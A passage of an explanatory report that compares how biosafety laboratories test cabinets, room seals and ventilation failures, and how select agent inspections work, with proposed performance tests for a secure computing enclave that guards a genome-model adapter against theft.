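In 168 records the inflow was exactly 0.50 metres per second, the limit. Song and colleagues say these cabinets have little safety margin and recommend watching them closely. Technicians might also have adjusted the fan until the cabinet just passed, or rounded up a reading slightly below the limit. An outsider who saw only "pass" would not know the reading was on the limit, which is a good reason to demand the raw numbers.

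The failure rates are shares of test records, not of cabinets, and each cabinet contributed about five records. The hospitals also volunteered, and Song and colleagues think these hospitals probably had better equipment than most. Other surveys they cite found pass rates of more than 77% in Turkish public health laboratories, 30% to 50% in four countries of South-East Asia, and 17.5% in veterinary institutes in northern China. These surveys may have used different pass marks, but many cabinets in daily use clearly do not perform as well as their design did in its type test.

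### A cabinet that failed when someone walked past

A cabinet can also meet its airflow specification and still leak. Parks and colleagues used the potassium iodide test on two independently certified models of Class II cabinet, here called A and B. In still air, both passed at every inflow of 0.41 metres per second or more.

The researchers then repeated the test while a person walked past eight times, about 90 centimetres from the front. Cabinet A failed at every airflow, including the one its manufacturer specified. It also failed when they opened and closed a nearby fridge door, and when a desk fan ran five metres away. Cabinet B passed all these tests at every airflow.

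The airflow readings would have misled a buyer. Cabinet A's design had passed its type test with an inflow of 0.78 metres per second, while B was set to only 0.45. A person walks at well over one metre per second and drags air along, so some disturbance is unsurprising, but B withstood it at the lower inflow. The difference presumably lies in the cabinets' detailed design, which a technician does not test when measuring airflow with an anemometer.

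Parks and colleagues tested only one example of each model, in one unventilated room, so the study cannot show how many cabinets share Cabinet A's weakness. It does show that a certified design running at its specified airflow may not contain particles in a busy laboratory, even if it passes a static test. Cabinet A also did well when an operator worked at it normally and nobody moved around her, so a laboratory could have used it for years without suspecting a problem.

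British guidance recommends testing open-fronted cabinets in high-containment laboratories under realistic disturbances. The US standard addresses disturbances partly by advising laboratories to install cabinets away from doors and draughts. This advice works only if staff follow it and nobody later puts equipment such as a fridge beside the cabinet.

The study also tested a simple cabinet that the researchers had built from sheet metal with hand tools. It protects only the operator and has no downward airflow to balance. It outperformed cabinet A in every condition, and its protection fell steadily as the inflow dropped, so its air speed was a better guide to its safety. Parks and colleagues suggest such cabinets for laboratories that cannot get regular certification, because local staff can check them with a basic anemometer.

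### Commissioning a laboratory

Commissioning, the testing of a whole facility before use, matters most for laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4 (BSL-3 and BSL-4), the two highest of four levels. BSL-3 laboratories handle microbes that can cause serious disease when people inhale them. The United States has built more than 1,000 BSL-3 laboratories and animal facilities, according to the catalogue entry for the *American national standard for testing and performance-verification methodologies for ventilation systems*.

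The room is the second barrier, in case something escapes from a cabinet. Its fans extract more air than they supply, so air flows in from the corridor whenever a door opens. Ziegler and Tremblay (2019), in *Boundary Integrity Testing of CL3 (BSL3) Biological Containment Laboratories*, cite US agriculture department guidance that at least 24 litres of air per second should flow in at each doorway, and that the pressure difference should be about 12 pascals, roughly one eight-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Engineers use smoke to confirm the direction of the airflow, check that the gauge readings match it, and scan any HEPA filters in the exhaust for leaks.

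The US standard for these tests is ANSI/ASSP Z9.14. It covers airflow, filters, failure tests and testers' qualifications, according to ANSI, which approves American standards. NIH's *ANSI/ASSP Z9.14-2020* (2020) describes it as a guide based on risk assessment and performance that can suit a facility of any size. The standard sets out test methods but lets the facility decide much of what counts as a pass.

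The University of California's *High-Containment Facility Operations, Maintenance, & Validation Standard* (2025) requires every BSL-3 facility to be verified under Z9.14 each year, but the facility's own risk assessment determines which parts of Z9.14 apply and what the acceptance criteria are. A local committee can approve exceptions, though not mainly to save money. This flexibility is reasonable, since a room for infected animals needs different tests from one where all the work happens in cabinets. But a relying party who reads that a laboratory "meets Z9.14" still has to ask which tests it ran and what acceptance criteria it used.

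### How airtight a laboratory has to be

While the fans run, inward airflow can make up for small gaps in the walls. The gaps matter more when staff disinfect the room by filling it with toxic gas, because they usually switch the ventilation off first and the gas can leak into neighbouring rooms.

The strictest test is pressure decay. Engineers seal the room, lower the pressure inside to 500 pascals below the pressure outside, and measure how quickly it rises. The room passes if at least 250 pascals of the difference remain after 20 minutes in two consecutive tests. The US Department of Agriculture requires this test for BSL-3 rooms designed for livestock, where the walls serve as the first barrier because the animals do not fit in cabinets. Canada requires it for similar rooms and for its level 4 laboratories.

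The US guidance reviewed by Ziegler and Tremblay has no numerical limit for an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory. The main federal manual states only that surfaces should be sealed. Some other rules give numbers, and the table applies several of them to a typical laboratory module of 6.7 by 3.3 by 3 metres, at a pressure difference of 250 pascals. The first figure in the table is a rough conversion from the pressure decay test.

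| Rule | Leak allowed, litres per second |
|---|---|
| Pressure decay test for livestock rooms and Canadian level 4 | About 0.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand, recommended | 2.2 |
| German guideline for level 3 | 3.8 |
| US agriculture department, containment greenhouses | 14.5 |
| Australia and New Zealand, upper limit with precautions | 22.4 |
| US guidance for ordinary BSL-3 | No number |

The upper Australian limit allows roughly 200 times as much leakage as the pressure decay test, yet many laboratories do not meet it. Ziegler and Tremblay reanalysed a study of 18 Australian level 3 facilities, two of which were structurally too weak to test. Of the other 16, ten met the looser limit and two met the stricter one.

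Ziegler and Tremblay recommend the greenhouse limit for ordinary level 3 laboratories, largely because 55% of the rooms in their data passed it, so they consider it challenging but achievable. Their employer, Merrick, is an engineering firm that specifies leakage limits for such laboratories and has an interest in limits that builders can meet. They also argue that good procedures can control the remaining leaks, which may well be true. However, passing a limit based on what builders usually achieve is weaker evidence of safety than passing one based on how much gas or how many microbes would harm someone next door.

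### Switching off the fans

Commissioning engineers also make equipment fail on purpose. If an exhaust fan stops while the supply fan keeps running, the pressure in the room rises and contaminated air can flow out under the door. The control system should shut off the supply, but fans and dampers take time to react. Tiffini Lovelace, an architect whose firm verifies such laboratories, told Tradeline (2014) that inward airflow is easy to maintain in normal conditions and that reversals start to appear during shutdown and restart.

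The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2014) sets out the tests for US BSL-3 laboratories that hold select agents. Engineers must first simulate the failure of an exhaust fan. If there is a spare fan, it must take over without air flowing out of the laboratory; otherwise, the air must come to a standstill. Engineers then cut the power to the supply and exhaust fans together and restore it. They must record the pressure or airflow during these tests.

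The laboratory passes if no air from inside crosses the containment boundary. The anteroom counts as inside, so air may flow back that far. A brief, weak rise in pressure is not automatically a failure. The engineers can repeat the test with a smoke stick, or with dry ice in a container of water, at the foot of the closed door and see which way the smoke or vapour moves. This is a sensible rule because the repeat test shows directly whether air is escaping, while a pressure reading is only indirect evidence.

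Under this policy, a BSL-3 laboratory that has passed the failure tests need not repeat them unless it makes a major change or has a major problem. Major changes include replacing a fan, repairing control wiring, altering the structure and reprogramming the building's control system. Major problems include frequent breakdowns and alarms that do not work. The laboratory must still check its airflow, alarms, filters, cabinets and seals at least once a year, but mostly during normal operation. A laboratory with no major changes or known problems could go ten years without testing how it handles a power cut.

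The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2023) is stricter for BSL-4 laboratories, requiring failure tests every 365 days as well as after major changes. The University of California lists fan and power failure tests among the annual records for its BSL-3 facilities, which is more than the federal policy requires.

### Why once a year?

Laboratories normally recertify cabinets and ventilation filters once a year, but nobody seems to have established that this is the right interval. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, looked for the evidence behind common laboratory practices in a project for the World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House. They found little evidence on how often laboratories should recertify this equipment. They also concluded that researchers do not fully understand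 how unplanned ventilation shutdowns affect containment, or how well sealants and wall panels hold up as they age.

The interval between tests limits how long a hidden fault can last. If faults arise at random times and only the annual test reveals them, a fault will go undetected for six months on average. Testing twice a year would halve that delay but double the cost and the interruptions.

The Beijing study suggests that one testing interval may not suit every cabinet. After adjusting for other factors, Song and colleagues found that the odds of passing every test with some margin were about 32 times as high for cabinets less than five years old as for those aged ten years or more. A laboratory might reasonably test its oldest cabinets more often. But the researchers had no detailed maintenance records, and their data came from routine annual tests, so they could not compare intervals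 directly.

### What makes a test informative

The best of these tests share six features, which an assessor could also look for in tests of a computing enclave:

1. The tester measures a quantity that bears on containment. The number of potassium iodide droplets that escape from a cabinet is such a quantity, and the brightness of its lamp is not.
2. She uses a harmless surrogate for the hazard where she can. Cabinet A's airflow readings looked good, and its weakness appeared only when the researchers released a mist and counted what came out.
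3. She knows the pass mark before she starts. Ziegler and Tremblay report that rules requiring a "sealed" room, with no definition, cause arguments during construction.
4. Her instrument is calibrated and sensitive enough for the limit. Engineers find it hard to measure leaks below about two litres per second directly, so they need a method such as pressure decay for the tightest rooms.
5. Someone has examined her ability to do the test. Britain's safety regulator warns that the sensitivity of smoke tests depends heavily on the skill of the person holding the smoke.
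6. Specified events trigger a new test, even if the last certificate has months to run. They include changes that a visitor could not see, such as new software in the system that controls the fans.

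## Performance tests for a computing enclave

An assessor can test an enclave with a harmless surrogate for the hazard, much as laboratories test a biosafety cabinet. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the US government's manual for assessing computer controls, warns that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

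The manual, known as SP 800-53A, divides assessors' work into three methods. They examine things such as policies or a firewall's settings by reading, inspecting or observing them. They interview the people involved. They test a control by running it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. For the university's output queue, an assessor could examine the review procedure and interview the reviewer, but only a test, in which she submits a forbidden file, would show whether the file gets out.

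### A week of simulated theft

*The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) describes one of the clearest published tests of this kind. The Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog within the department, which manages federal land, spent a week trying to move data out of a cloud system that held personal details of tens of thousands of federal employees. The department relied on data loss prevention software, which should inspect outgoing traffic, block anything that looks sensitive and alert security staff.

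The department gave the testers a copy of the system with the same data and security controls, so that the tests would not disrupt real work. The testers generated fictitious personal records that followed the formatting rules for real ones, so that the security software would treat them as genuine. They then tried to send out sets of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 records by well-known methods, using an account with no special privileges and installing no extra tools. They watched the department's logs and incident tracker as they worked. Security staff could cut off the testing machine at any time, which would have ended the exercise.

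The testers ran more than 100 tests, and the software blocked none of them and raised no alarm. More than a gigabyte of data, containing over 30 million fake records, left the system without anyone stopping it.

The last test was the most informative. The testers dropped all attempts at concealment and designed it to set off the alarm, but it went unnoticed, as the stealthy tests had. The department therefore could not argue that its software missed only skilled thieves.

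One control did work. When the testers simulated an infected machine trying to contact servers that criminals use to direct malware, the department or the federal cybersecurity agency blocked all of the dozens of attempts.

The department had never run the regular tests of its data loss prevention that federal rules required, although the system had been in the cloud for years. It agreed to start running them. The inspector general will treat the main recommendation as implemented only when its own retest succeeds. It had reason to require this, because it had closed its 2015 recommendations on cloud systems based on information it received at the time, and later found that some of the problems remained. A funder could set the same condition for an enclave that fails a test.

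### A test plan for the four claims

The same approach suits the university's enclave. The table gives one test for each of its four claims. The five-minute alert for administrators comes from the precise version of the first claim. The other numbers are illustrative, and the university and its funder would have to agree on them before the first test.

| Claim | Harmless surrogate | What the assessor measures | Pass mark |
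|---|---|---|---|
| The weights cannot leave | A marked dummy adapter of 200 megabytes | Bytes that arrive outside, and minutes until an alert when administrators attempt a copy | Nothing arrives from a researcher account or a lone administrator; alert within 5 minutes |
| Only approved people reach the model | Accounts for 20 invented researchers | Minutes between revoking an account and the last query it gets answered | No more than 15 for any account |
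| Every output is checked before release | Files containing harmless DNA sequences that the operator has added to its list of forbidden ones | Marked files released, and ordinary files wrongly held | No marked file released; at most 5% of ordinary files held |
| The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them unnoticed | 300 seeded events, and a harmless change to one log entry | Events missing or wrongly recorded, and minutes until an alert about the change | None missing or wrong; alert within 5 minutes |

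For the first claim, the best dummy is probably a real adapter the university has trained on something harmless, such as yeast genomes. It would have the same format and size as the dangerous one, so a control that inspects files should treat the two alike. A file of random numbers might be blocked or get through for reasons unrelated to how the enclave handles weights.

The assessor tries to send a copy out by each route named in the claim, marking each copy differently so that she can tell which route it took if it arrives. She should first send a copy to her receiving server from a computer outside the enclave, because if the server is misconfigured, every trial will look like a successful block. She also needs to test the daily cap of 50 megabytes, for instance by submitting 60 megabytes of harmless results that a reviewer has approved and measuring how much gets out.

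The second test measures how quickly the enclave shuts out someone who has lost approval. Many computer systems check a password at login and then leave the session open for hours, so a user can keep working after an administrator disables the account. Each invented researcher should therefore be logged in and sending a query every minute when the administrator revokes the account. The pass mark applies to the account that takes longest to shut out, not the average, because a thief needs only one that still works.

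A test that times only how quickly an enclave disables an account can also miss delays in reporting departures. If an enclave disables accounts within a minute of being notified, but notice of a scientist's departure from the university takes three weeks to arrive, the account is open to misuse for those three weeks. The assessor could ask the university's personnel office to process the departure of an invented researcher and start timing at that point.

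To test the third claim, the operator adds harmless DNA sequences to the list of sequences its screening software should stop, and the assessor submits files that contain them. The test shows whether every file goes through the screen and whether a match holds it back. It can't show whether the list contains the right dangerous sequences. Biologists would have to judge that by reading the list.

The inspector should mix the marked files with ordinary ones, because a checker that rejected everything would never release a marked file. Researchers could not work with such a checker and would soon press for exceptions. If people do the checking, they should not know which week the test will happen.

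The fourth test checks the enclave's log against an independent record. The assessor performs 300 actions over a week, including logins, failed logins, queries and file submissions, and writes down the time and account for each. She then asks for the complete log and compares it with her list. Her actions should cover every tool researchers can use, in case one does not write to the log. An entry under the wrong account counts as a failure, since an investigator who relied on it would suspect the wrong person.

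Finally, an administrator tries to alter one of the seeded entries, and the assessor checks whether this triggers an alert. Some logs also use cryptography to make tampering detectable, which gives outsiders more assurance than a single trial.

### Evidence on output checking

The third of the four claims has the most relevant evidence, because trusted research environments already check files before release. Two staff members typically check each output, according to SACRO, a British project on partly automating the work. Software can screen a file first and flag for staff what the file might reveal.

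*Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* used synthetic data to show how patient records could accidentally leave such an environment. The examples came from experience at PIONEER, a British research environment for health data. Saved data files, saved machine-learning models and formatted text reports are all ordinary outputs, but any of them could contain records of individual patients, and neither size nor format reliably revealed the problem. The study concludes that automated detection is insufficient and that people who know the field still need to inspect files by hand.

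The machine-learning example matters most for the university because an adapter is also a saved model. A rule that allows "small model files" to leave for publication could let an adapter through. The study showed what such files can contain but did not measure how often reviewers miss them. There seems to be no published figure for how often trained output checkers release a planted file, although any research environment could produce one by running the test in the table.

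An assessor who tested only reviewers' skill could miss that researchers were able to export files without review. *The challenges of replication* describes two environments for English health records. NHS England's environment had an independent checking team. In the Greater Manchester Care Record, a second analyst had to check all results before export, but the software did not enforce this, so researchers could export unchecked files. The operators relied on training users to follow the rule and planned to enforce it technically in the next version.

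According to *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)*, the ERICA research platform, which is built on public cloud services, lets no file leave until a "project controller" approves it. The project's own chief investigator usually appoints the controller, who may therefore be a close colleague of the person requesting the export. But ERICA also logs every file movement and archives a full copy of every file exported through its hub. An assessor could search the whole archive for files without a matching approval, and review some of the approved ones to see whether she agrees. That would reveal failures with real files as well as planted ones, at least for files that left through the hub.

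### Switching off the safeguards

Engineers commission a containment laboratory partly by stopping its fans. The equivalent test for an enclave is to switch off the log server, the identity service and the output checker one at a time, and see whether the system fails closed or fails open. It fails closed if it stops releasing things when a safeguard breaks, and fails open if it carries on without the safeguard.

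| Switched off | What the assessor tries | The enclave passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Log server | Logging in, querying the model and releasing an ordinary file | Nothing is answered or released until logging resumes or a backup logger takes over |
| Identity service | Logging in with a valid account, and continuing an open session | New logins fail and open sessions end within 15 minutes |
| Output checker | Submitting one marked file and ten ordinary ones | All 11 files wait, and the checker examines each of them after it restarts |

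As in laboratories, the restart needs as much attention as the failure. For example, an output checker might restart with a long queue and release files that have waited past a time limit. The assessor should also cut power to everything at once, because the safeguards may restart more slowly than the service that releases files.

An enclave could fail the log server test and still comply with federal standards. NIST's control on logging failures, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires the organisation to alert staff and take whatever further action it has chosen. NIST's examples include shutting the system down and overwriting the oldest records, and the organisation may choose to do nothing more. NIST's baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- and high-risk systems, do not include a stricter version of the control that shuts down or restricts the system.

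NIST's guidance in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* lets an organisation keep its core work running if it decides that a logging failure is not serious enough to stop it. This makes sense for a hospital, where a shutdown could harm patients. Most research with a genome model can wait a few hours, but during an outbreak scientists may need quick answers about a new virus. A backup logger would let them keep working without leaving a gap in the records. Without one, the operator of an enclave that keeps answering queries while its log server is down can't honestly claim that the logs are complete.

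A more general control, described in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, requires a system to fail in a known state. The organisation specifies the state and the types of failure, so a relying party should ask to see those specifications and ask whether anyone has tested the system against them.

An enclave that fails open during these tests might expose the real model, so the university should run them before it loads the weights. For later rounds, it could test a copy of the enclave that holds only the dummy adapter, provided somebody checks that the copy has the same settings as the original.

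### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the assessor submits 300 marked files to the output check, and it stops them all. The true failure rate might still be above zero, since she could have been lucky. If the check fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so *np* must be about 3. This gives a convenient rule:

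> upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A checker that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about one time in 20. The rule slightly overstates the bound for small numbers of trials, so the table gives exact values.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
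| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 20 invented researchers in the test plan are therefore fairly weak evidence. Even if the enclave shut out all 20 in time, it might still be too slow to shut out one account in seven.

Finding no errors in a sample may support only a modest claim about the whole collection. In *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, two auditors reviewed 400 Japanese patient narratives from which software was supposed to have removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers, and found none remaining. If the sample had been random, the upper bound on the share of narratives still containing identifiers would be 0.75%, or 75 in a collection of 10,000. The sample also covered only cancer types with at least 50 verifiable cases, so it provides no direct evidence about rarer ones. The researchers rightly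 say that identifiers may remain outside the sample, and they plan to add automated checks before releasing data.

Whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable depends on what happens to someone who gets caught. If the enclave rejects a forbidden file and lets the researcher try again, a thief who submits 100 files has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If staff suspend the account and investigate after the first rejected file, that chance falls to about 1%. The assessor should therefore measure how staff respond to a caught file as well as whether they catch it.

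The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Screening software normally treats the same file the same way every time, so submitting it 300 times provides little more evidence than submitting it once. The assessor needs 300 different files. Repetition is more useful with human reviewers, because the same person might catch a file one day and miss it another.

The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to the kinds of trial the assessor ran. Suppose the Interior Department's testers had tried only to contact malware servers, and the defences had blocked all 36 attempts. The upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 8%, and the department could have reported that its defences had passed. In the actual tests, every attempt to send personal records out of the same system succeeded.

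A good result on one set of systems may not carry over to another. In 2021, the Interior Department Office of Inspector General ran simulated attacks on all the public-facing systems that the department hosted on its own premises. The department detected the attacks and responded as agreed, and the inspector general closed the evaluation. The inspector general's later cloud test involved a different system and started from the inside. The 2021 result was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it as evidence that the department would notice a theft.

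An adversary makes this worse because he chooses the route. If the assessor spreads 300 trials evenly over five routes out of the enclave and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for each route is about 5%. If she runs 295 trials through the output queue and five through the backup system, the bound for the backup system is 45%, and a thief who knows this will try the backups. Reporting only "300 tests, no failures" would hide this difference. A report should give the number of trials for each route and list any untested routes.

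Some routes may be missing from the list. The Interior Department's inspector general checked eight payment-card purchases of cloud services and found that seven had not gone through the required registration. Systems missing from the department's inventory do not receive its yearly security review. Testing known systems, however often, would not reveal a leak from a server the assessor does not know about. Testers who attack the enclave without a fixed script have a better chance of finding such a leak.

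### Where the laboratory analogy breaks

An enclave's average leakage is a poor guide to its safety, because a thief can look for the one small gap and use it every day. This differs from testing a room for air leaks, where engineers can measure total leakage and treat a low figure as a good result, because the flow through a gap depends on the pressure and the gap's size.

A stolen adapter also does damage differently from an escaped microbe. A cabinet can pass the potassium iodide test with up to 62 droplets on the membranes, which is reasonable because a smaller dose of most microbes is less likely to infect anyone. A thief, however, needs only one complete copy of the adapter. A microbe that escapes into a laboratory may die on the bench, and staff can disinfect the room and treat or isolate anyone exposed. The university can't recall a copied file and may never find out how many further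 copies exist.

Enclaves also change much faster than laboratories. A laboratory's ducts and walls may stay the same for years, so annual testing is at least plausible. An enclave might receive weekly software updates, any of which could reopen a route that the assessor found closed. US policy for BSL-3 laboratories requires new failure tests after someone reprograms the building's control system. The same rule would make the university retest its enclave almost constantly.

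An annual test would be far too infrequent. If an update broke output screening the day after a test, a thief who needs four days to remove the adapter would have almost a year before the next test.

### Retesting after every change

Computers can repeat many of the tests without a technician, which is the best reply to these objections. A technician has to bring instruments to a cabinet to test it, but a script can try to send dummy files out of the enclave by every known route each night for almost nothing. The university could also install each update on a copy of the enclave first, run the script there, and reject the update if a file gets out.

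Official standards already support parts of this. NIST (2016) describes a series of publications on automating the assessment of most controls in its main catalogue by comparing a system's actual state with its intended state. One control in that catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, calls for tests in which organisations try to remove information, but lets them decide how often to run the tests. The Quebec government's version, *SC-07(10) Prévention de l’exfiltration* (2026), requires the tests every year and after any significant change.

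If tests are required only after "significant" changes, an operator can avoid them by calling an awkward update minor. The university's enclave should instead have a list of changes that trigger the tests, including any change to the firewall, storage, identity service, output queue, logging system or the software that researchers use. If the tests are automatic, there is little reason to exempt small changes.

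Someone still has to choose the trials when the tests are automated. A script that sends 300 files every night will record 109,500 clean trials in a year, and the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below 0.003%. That figure would be meaningless, because the script has mostly repeated the same 300 trials. If an engineer adds a backup server in June and nobody adds it to the script, the script will keep recording clean trials even if the new server would fail the test.

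People are also harder to test automatically than software. A reviewer who received dozens of planted files each day would have less time for real ones and would soon learn to recognise the plants. The university could run the software tests every night and plant files for reviewers only occasionally, though it would then take many months to collect 300 trials.

The operator's staff would normally write the script, run it and report the results, so a funder would again depend on the operator's word. It would help if the raw results went straight to the assessor, and if she could add new trials at short notice after seeing what had changed since her last visit.

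## Site inspections under the select agent programme

The tests described so far mostly cover machines and routes that somebody has already listed. An inspector who visits an enclave can open a cupboard that isn't on any plan, or ask a technician what he does when the review queue is long. US government inspectors have visited biological laboratories in this way since 2003, under the Federal Select Agent Program. They have recorded thousands of findings but missed some serious failures.

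### What the programme covers

The select agent list covers pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals, plants, or animal and plant products. It includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola and smallpox viruses, foot-and-mouth disease virus, ricin and several crop pathogens. Congress ordered controls on these agents in two laws of 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001.

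Two agencies run the programme. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that threaten people, and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten animals or plants. Both regulate the "overlap" agents, which APHIS (2024) defines as severe threats to public health and to animals or animal products. APHIS inspects CDC's own laboratories, so that CDC does not regulate itself.

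An organisation that wants to hold a select agent must register its rooms, its planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before it gets a certificate. The FBI checks each person's records, and approval lasts three years. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report, 230 organisations and 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. The FBI's checks that year identified 18 people whom the law bars from access.

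Every organisation must renew its registration at least every three years, and the renewal inspection covers all its registered rooms and documents. Between renewals, inspectors make shorter "verification" visits to the riskiest areas and check whether the organisation has fixed earlier problems. According to Federal Select Agent Program slides from 2024, CDC decides how often to visit each organisation using a complexity score based on factors such as its size, its agents, its work with animals and its compliance history. Those scoring 100 or more can expect a visit every year, and most others get one visit between renewals. APHIS's organisations and all BSL-4 laboratories are also inspected annually.

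The programme made 196 inspections in 2024. The table counts each one under its main purpose.

| Type of inspection | Number in 2024 | What inspectors review |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 141 | The riskiest areas, and earlier corrections |
| Renewal | 24 | All registered rooms and documents |
| Amendment | 15 | New rooms or other changes |
| Maximum containment | 9 | BSL-4 laboratories |
| New registration | 5 | Everything, before approval |
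| Compliance | 2 | A specific problem |

Inspectors announce renewal inspections in advance but may make verification visits unannounced. The regulations entitle them to enter without warning and copy records, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* (2006) sets out for plant pathogens. In practice, even these visits often come with some notice. According to the 2024 slides, the lead inspector contacts the organisation on the day of the inspection or the day before.

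CDC once aimed to make about 30% of its inspections unannounced. HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) reports that CDC missed that goal in 2013 and 2014, beat it in 2015, and had no formal policy for deciding which visits to announce. With a day's notice, an enclave's staff could easily unplug a forbidden cable, whereas a laboratory could not replace its ventilation in that time.

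### One inspection, step by step

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018), inspectors usually start by reading the registration, the safety and security plans, earlier inspection reports and any promised corrections. They may also look up the scientists' grants and publications for a more detailed view of their work. This is a useful check because the laboratory wrote those documents for a different audience. An enclave's assessor could likewise read papers by the model's users, looking for results that could not have come from the files recorded as released.

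For an announced visit, staff upload their records about three weeks ahead and the lead inspector arranges interviews, according to later Federal Select Agent Program training slides. Staff can also predict many of the questions, because the programme's *Preparing for Inspection* offers more than 30 checklists for download, on subjects ranging from security and training to individual viruses. Publishing the checklists helps honest laboratories fix faults early, but careless ones can use them to decide what to put right just for the visit.

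The visit lasts between one day and two weeks. Inspectors normally tour the laboratories and storage areas first, comparing the agents in the freezers with the inventory list. They also look at the ventilation plant, the security arrangements and sometimes shipping. They then review the records, including certificates for cabinets and filters and the results of the facility's airflow tests. They do not normally repeat these tests.

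Inspectors interview staff throughout the inspection. The programme asks for the most knowledgeable person on each subject, or the next most knowledgeable if that person is away. These people can accurately describe how a system should work, but the person who wrote a procedure may not know that the night shift ignores it. Inspectors can also question support staff, and an enclave's assessor should make sure to do so.

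Some of this work no longer requires a visit. CDC and APHIS began remote inspections in April 2020, during the pandemic, and have kept them for some purposes. In a hybrid inspection, inspectors can review documents and interview staff remotely. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Future of FSAP Inspections* (2022) says that they can then use their time on site for containment, inventory, decontamination systems and other physical parts of the laboratory. The same split would suit an enclave, because an assessor can read its policies and network diagrams from anywhere.

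The programme aims to issue its inspection report within 30 business days. If inspectors find an urgent danger, it notifies the laboratory within 10 business days. Under the 2018 procedure, the laboratory had 30 business days to upload its response and 14 to dispute a finding.

Each organisation must also inspect itself every year. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Annual Inspection Guidance*, it should check whether staff have implemented the safety and security plans, whether emergency equipment works, and whether people have had their training. In a 2018 review of 21 organisations, HHS OIG reported that 18 had inspected every area in each of the three years examined. However, 18 CDC inspectors raised concerns that such self-inspections were not thorough or well documented enough.

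### What inspectors find

The annual report for 2024 gives no count of findings, and the best published figures are from 2013 to 2015. HHS OIG counted 8,111 "observations", meaning instances of possible non-compliance, in CDC's 500 inspections over that period, or about 16 per inspection. Each of the 275 organisations inspected had at least two observations, one had 161, and the median was 22. About 31% of the observations concerned biosafety and 29% concerned security.

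This total, like the cabinet failure rates from Beijing, counts trivial and dangerous faults together. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts example violations into low, moderate and serious, but the annual report does not give the number of findings at each level.

An organisation found to have systemic problems after an inspection can agree to a corrective action plan, which the programme monitors. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. The programme can also suspend or revoke a registration and refer cases to investigators. CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance* gives the maximum civil penalty as $250,000 per violation for a person and $500,000 for an organisation.

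In 2024, one organisation entered a corrective action plan and another faced referral over its inventory and records. No organisation lost its registration, even temporarily. A later Federal Select Agent Program summary covers 164 inspection reports issued in 2025, when inspectors found two problems that required immediate action.

The annual report concludes that most laboratories comply, "as evidenced by the small number of compliance issues identified in this report". That is weak evidence, because the report counts enforcement actions and leaves out ordinary findings. The same figures could come from strict inspections of excellent laboratories or lenient inspections of mediocre ones. Any annual figures published on enclaves should include every finding, its severity and how long the operator took to fix it.

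### The unreported infections at Texas A&M

In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University leaned in to clean a chamber used for experiments with airborne *Brucella*. She caught brucellosis, which causes long-lasting fevers, and doctors diagnosed it in April. The university should have told CDC immediately but did not. It also failed to report blood tests from the same year that showed three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

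CDC had made a routine inspection in early 2006, around the time of the accident, and had looked at the laboratories, plans and records. The researcher had not yet been diagnosed, so there was no record of an infection. An inspector who came six months later might have learned of the infection, but only from health records or a colleague who knew about it, because the university's incident reports would not have mentioned it.

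The Sunshine Project, a small Texas group that campaigned against biological weapons, exposed the failure by asking for the university's records under the state's public information law. The university reported the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, about a year late. The group then publicised the Q fever exposures, and CDC suspended all the university's select agent work. When inspectors returned that summer, they found missing vials and evidence that people had worked with select agents without approval. The university paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

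The inspectors' second visit went much better because they knew something was wrong. Problems with records were also common among universities in the programme's early years. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations* found weaknesses at 11 of the 15 universities it audited, including poor inventory or access records. A clean inspection report in those years may therefore have been weak evidence that a university's controls were sound.

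Under-reporting probably did not end with Texas A&M. From 2013 to 2015, nearly three-quarters of the organisations that CDC oversaw reported no theft, loss or release. CDC officials told HHS OIG that a laboratory with no reports for several years might pose more of a risk than one that reports regularly. The government's confidential channels for raising concerns have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

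An enclave's assessor could make it harder for the operator to leave incidents unreported by asking for records that the operator did not write for her. For example, if a researcher emailed the help desk months earlier to say that he could see someone else's files, the ticket should still exist even if nobody logged a security incident.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, killed them with gamma radiation and sent them to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. In May 2015, a company in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of the supposedly dead samples and told CDC. The Defense Department then tested the 33 batches Dugway still had in stock and found live spores in 17. The department's review, published that July, found that Dugway had sent live anthrax to 86 laboratories over about a decade.

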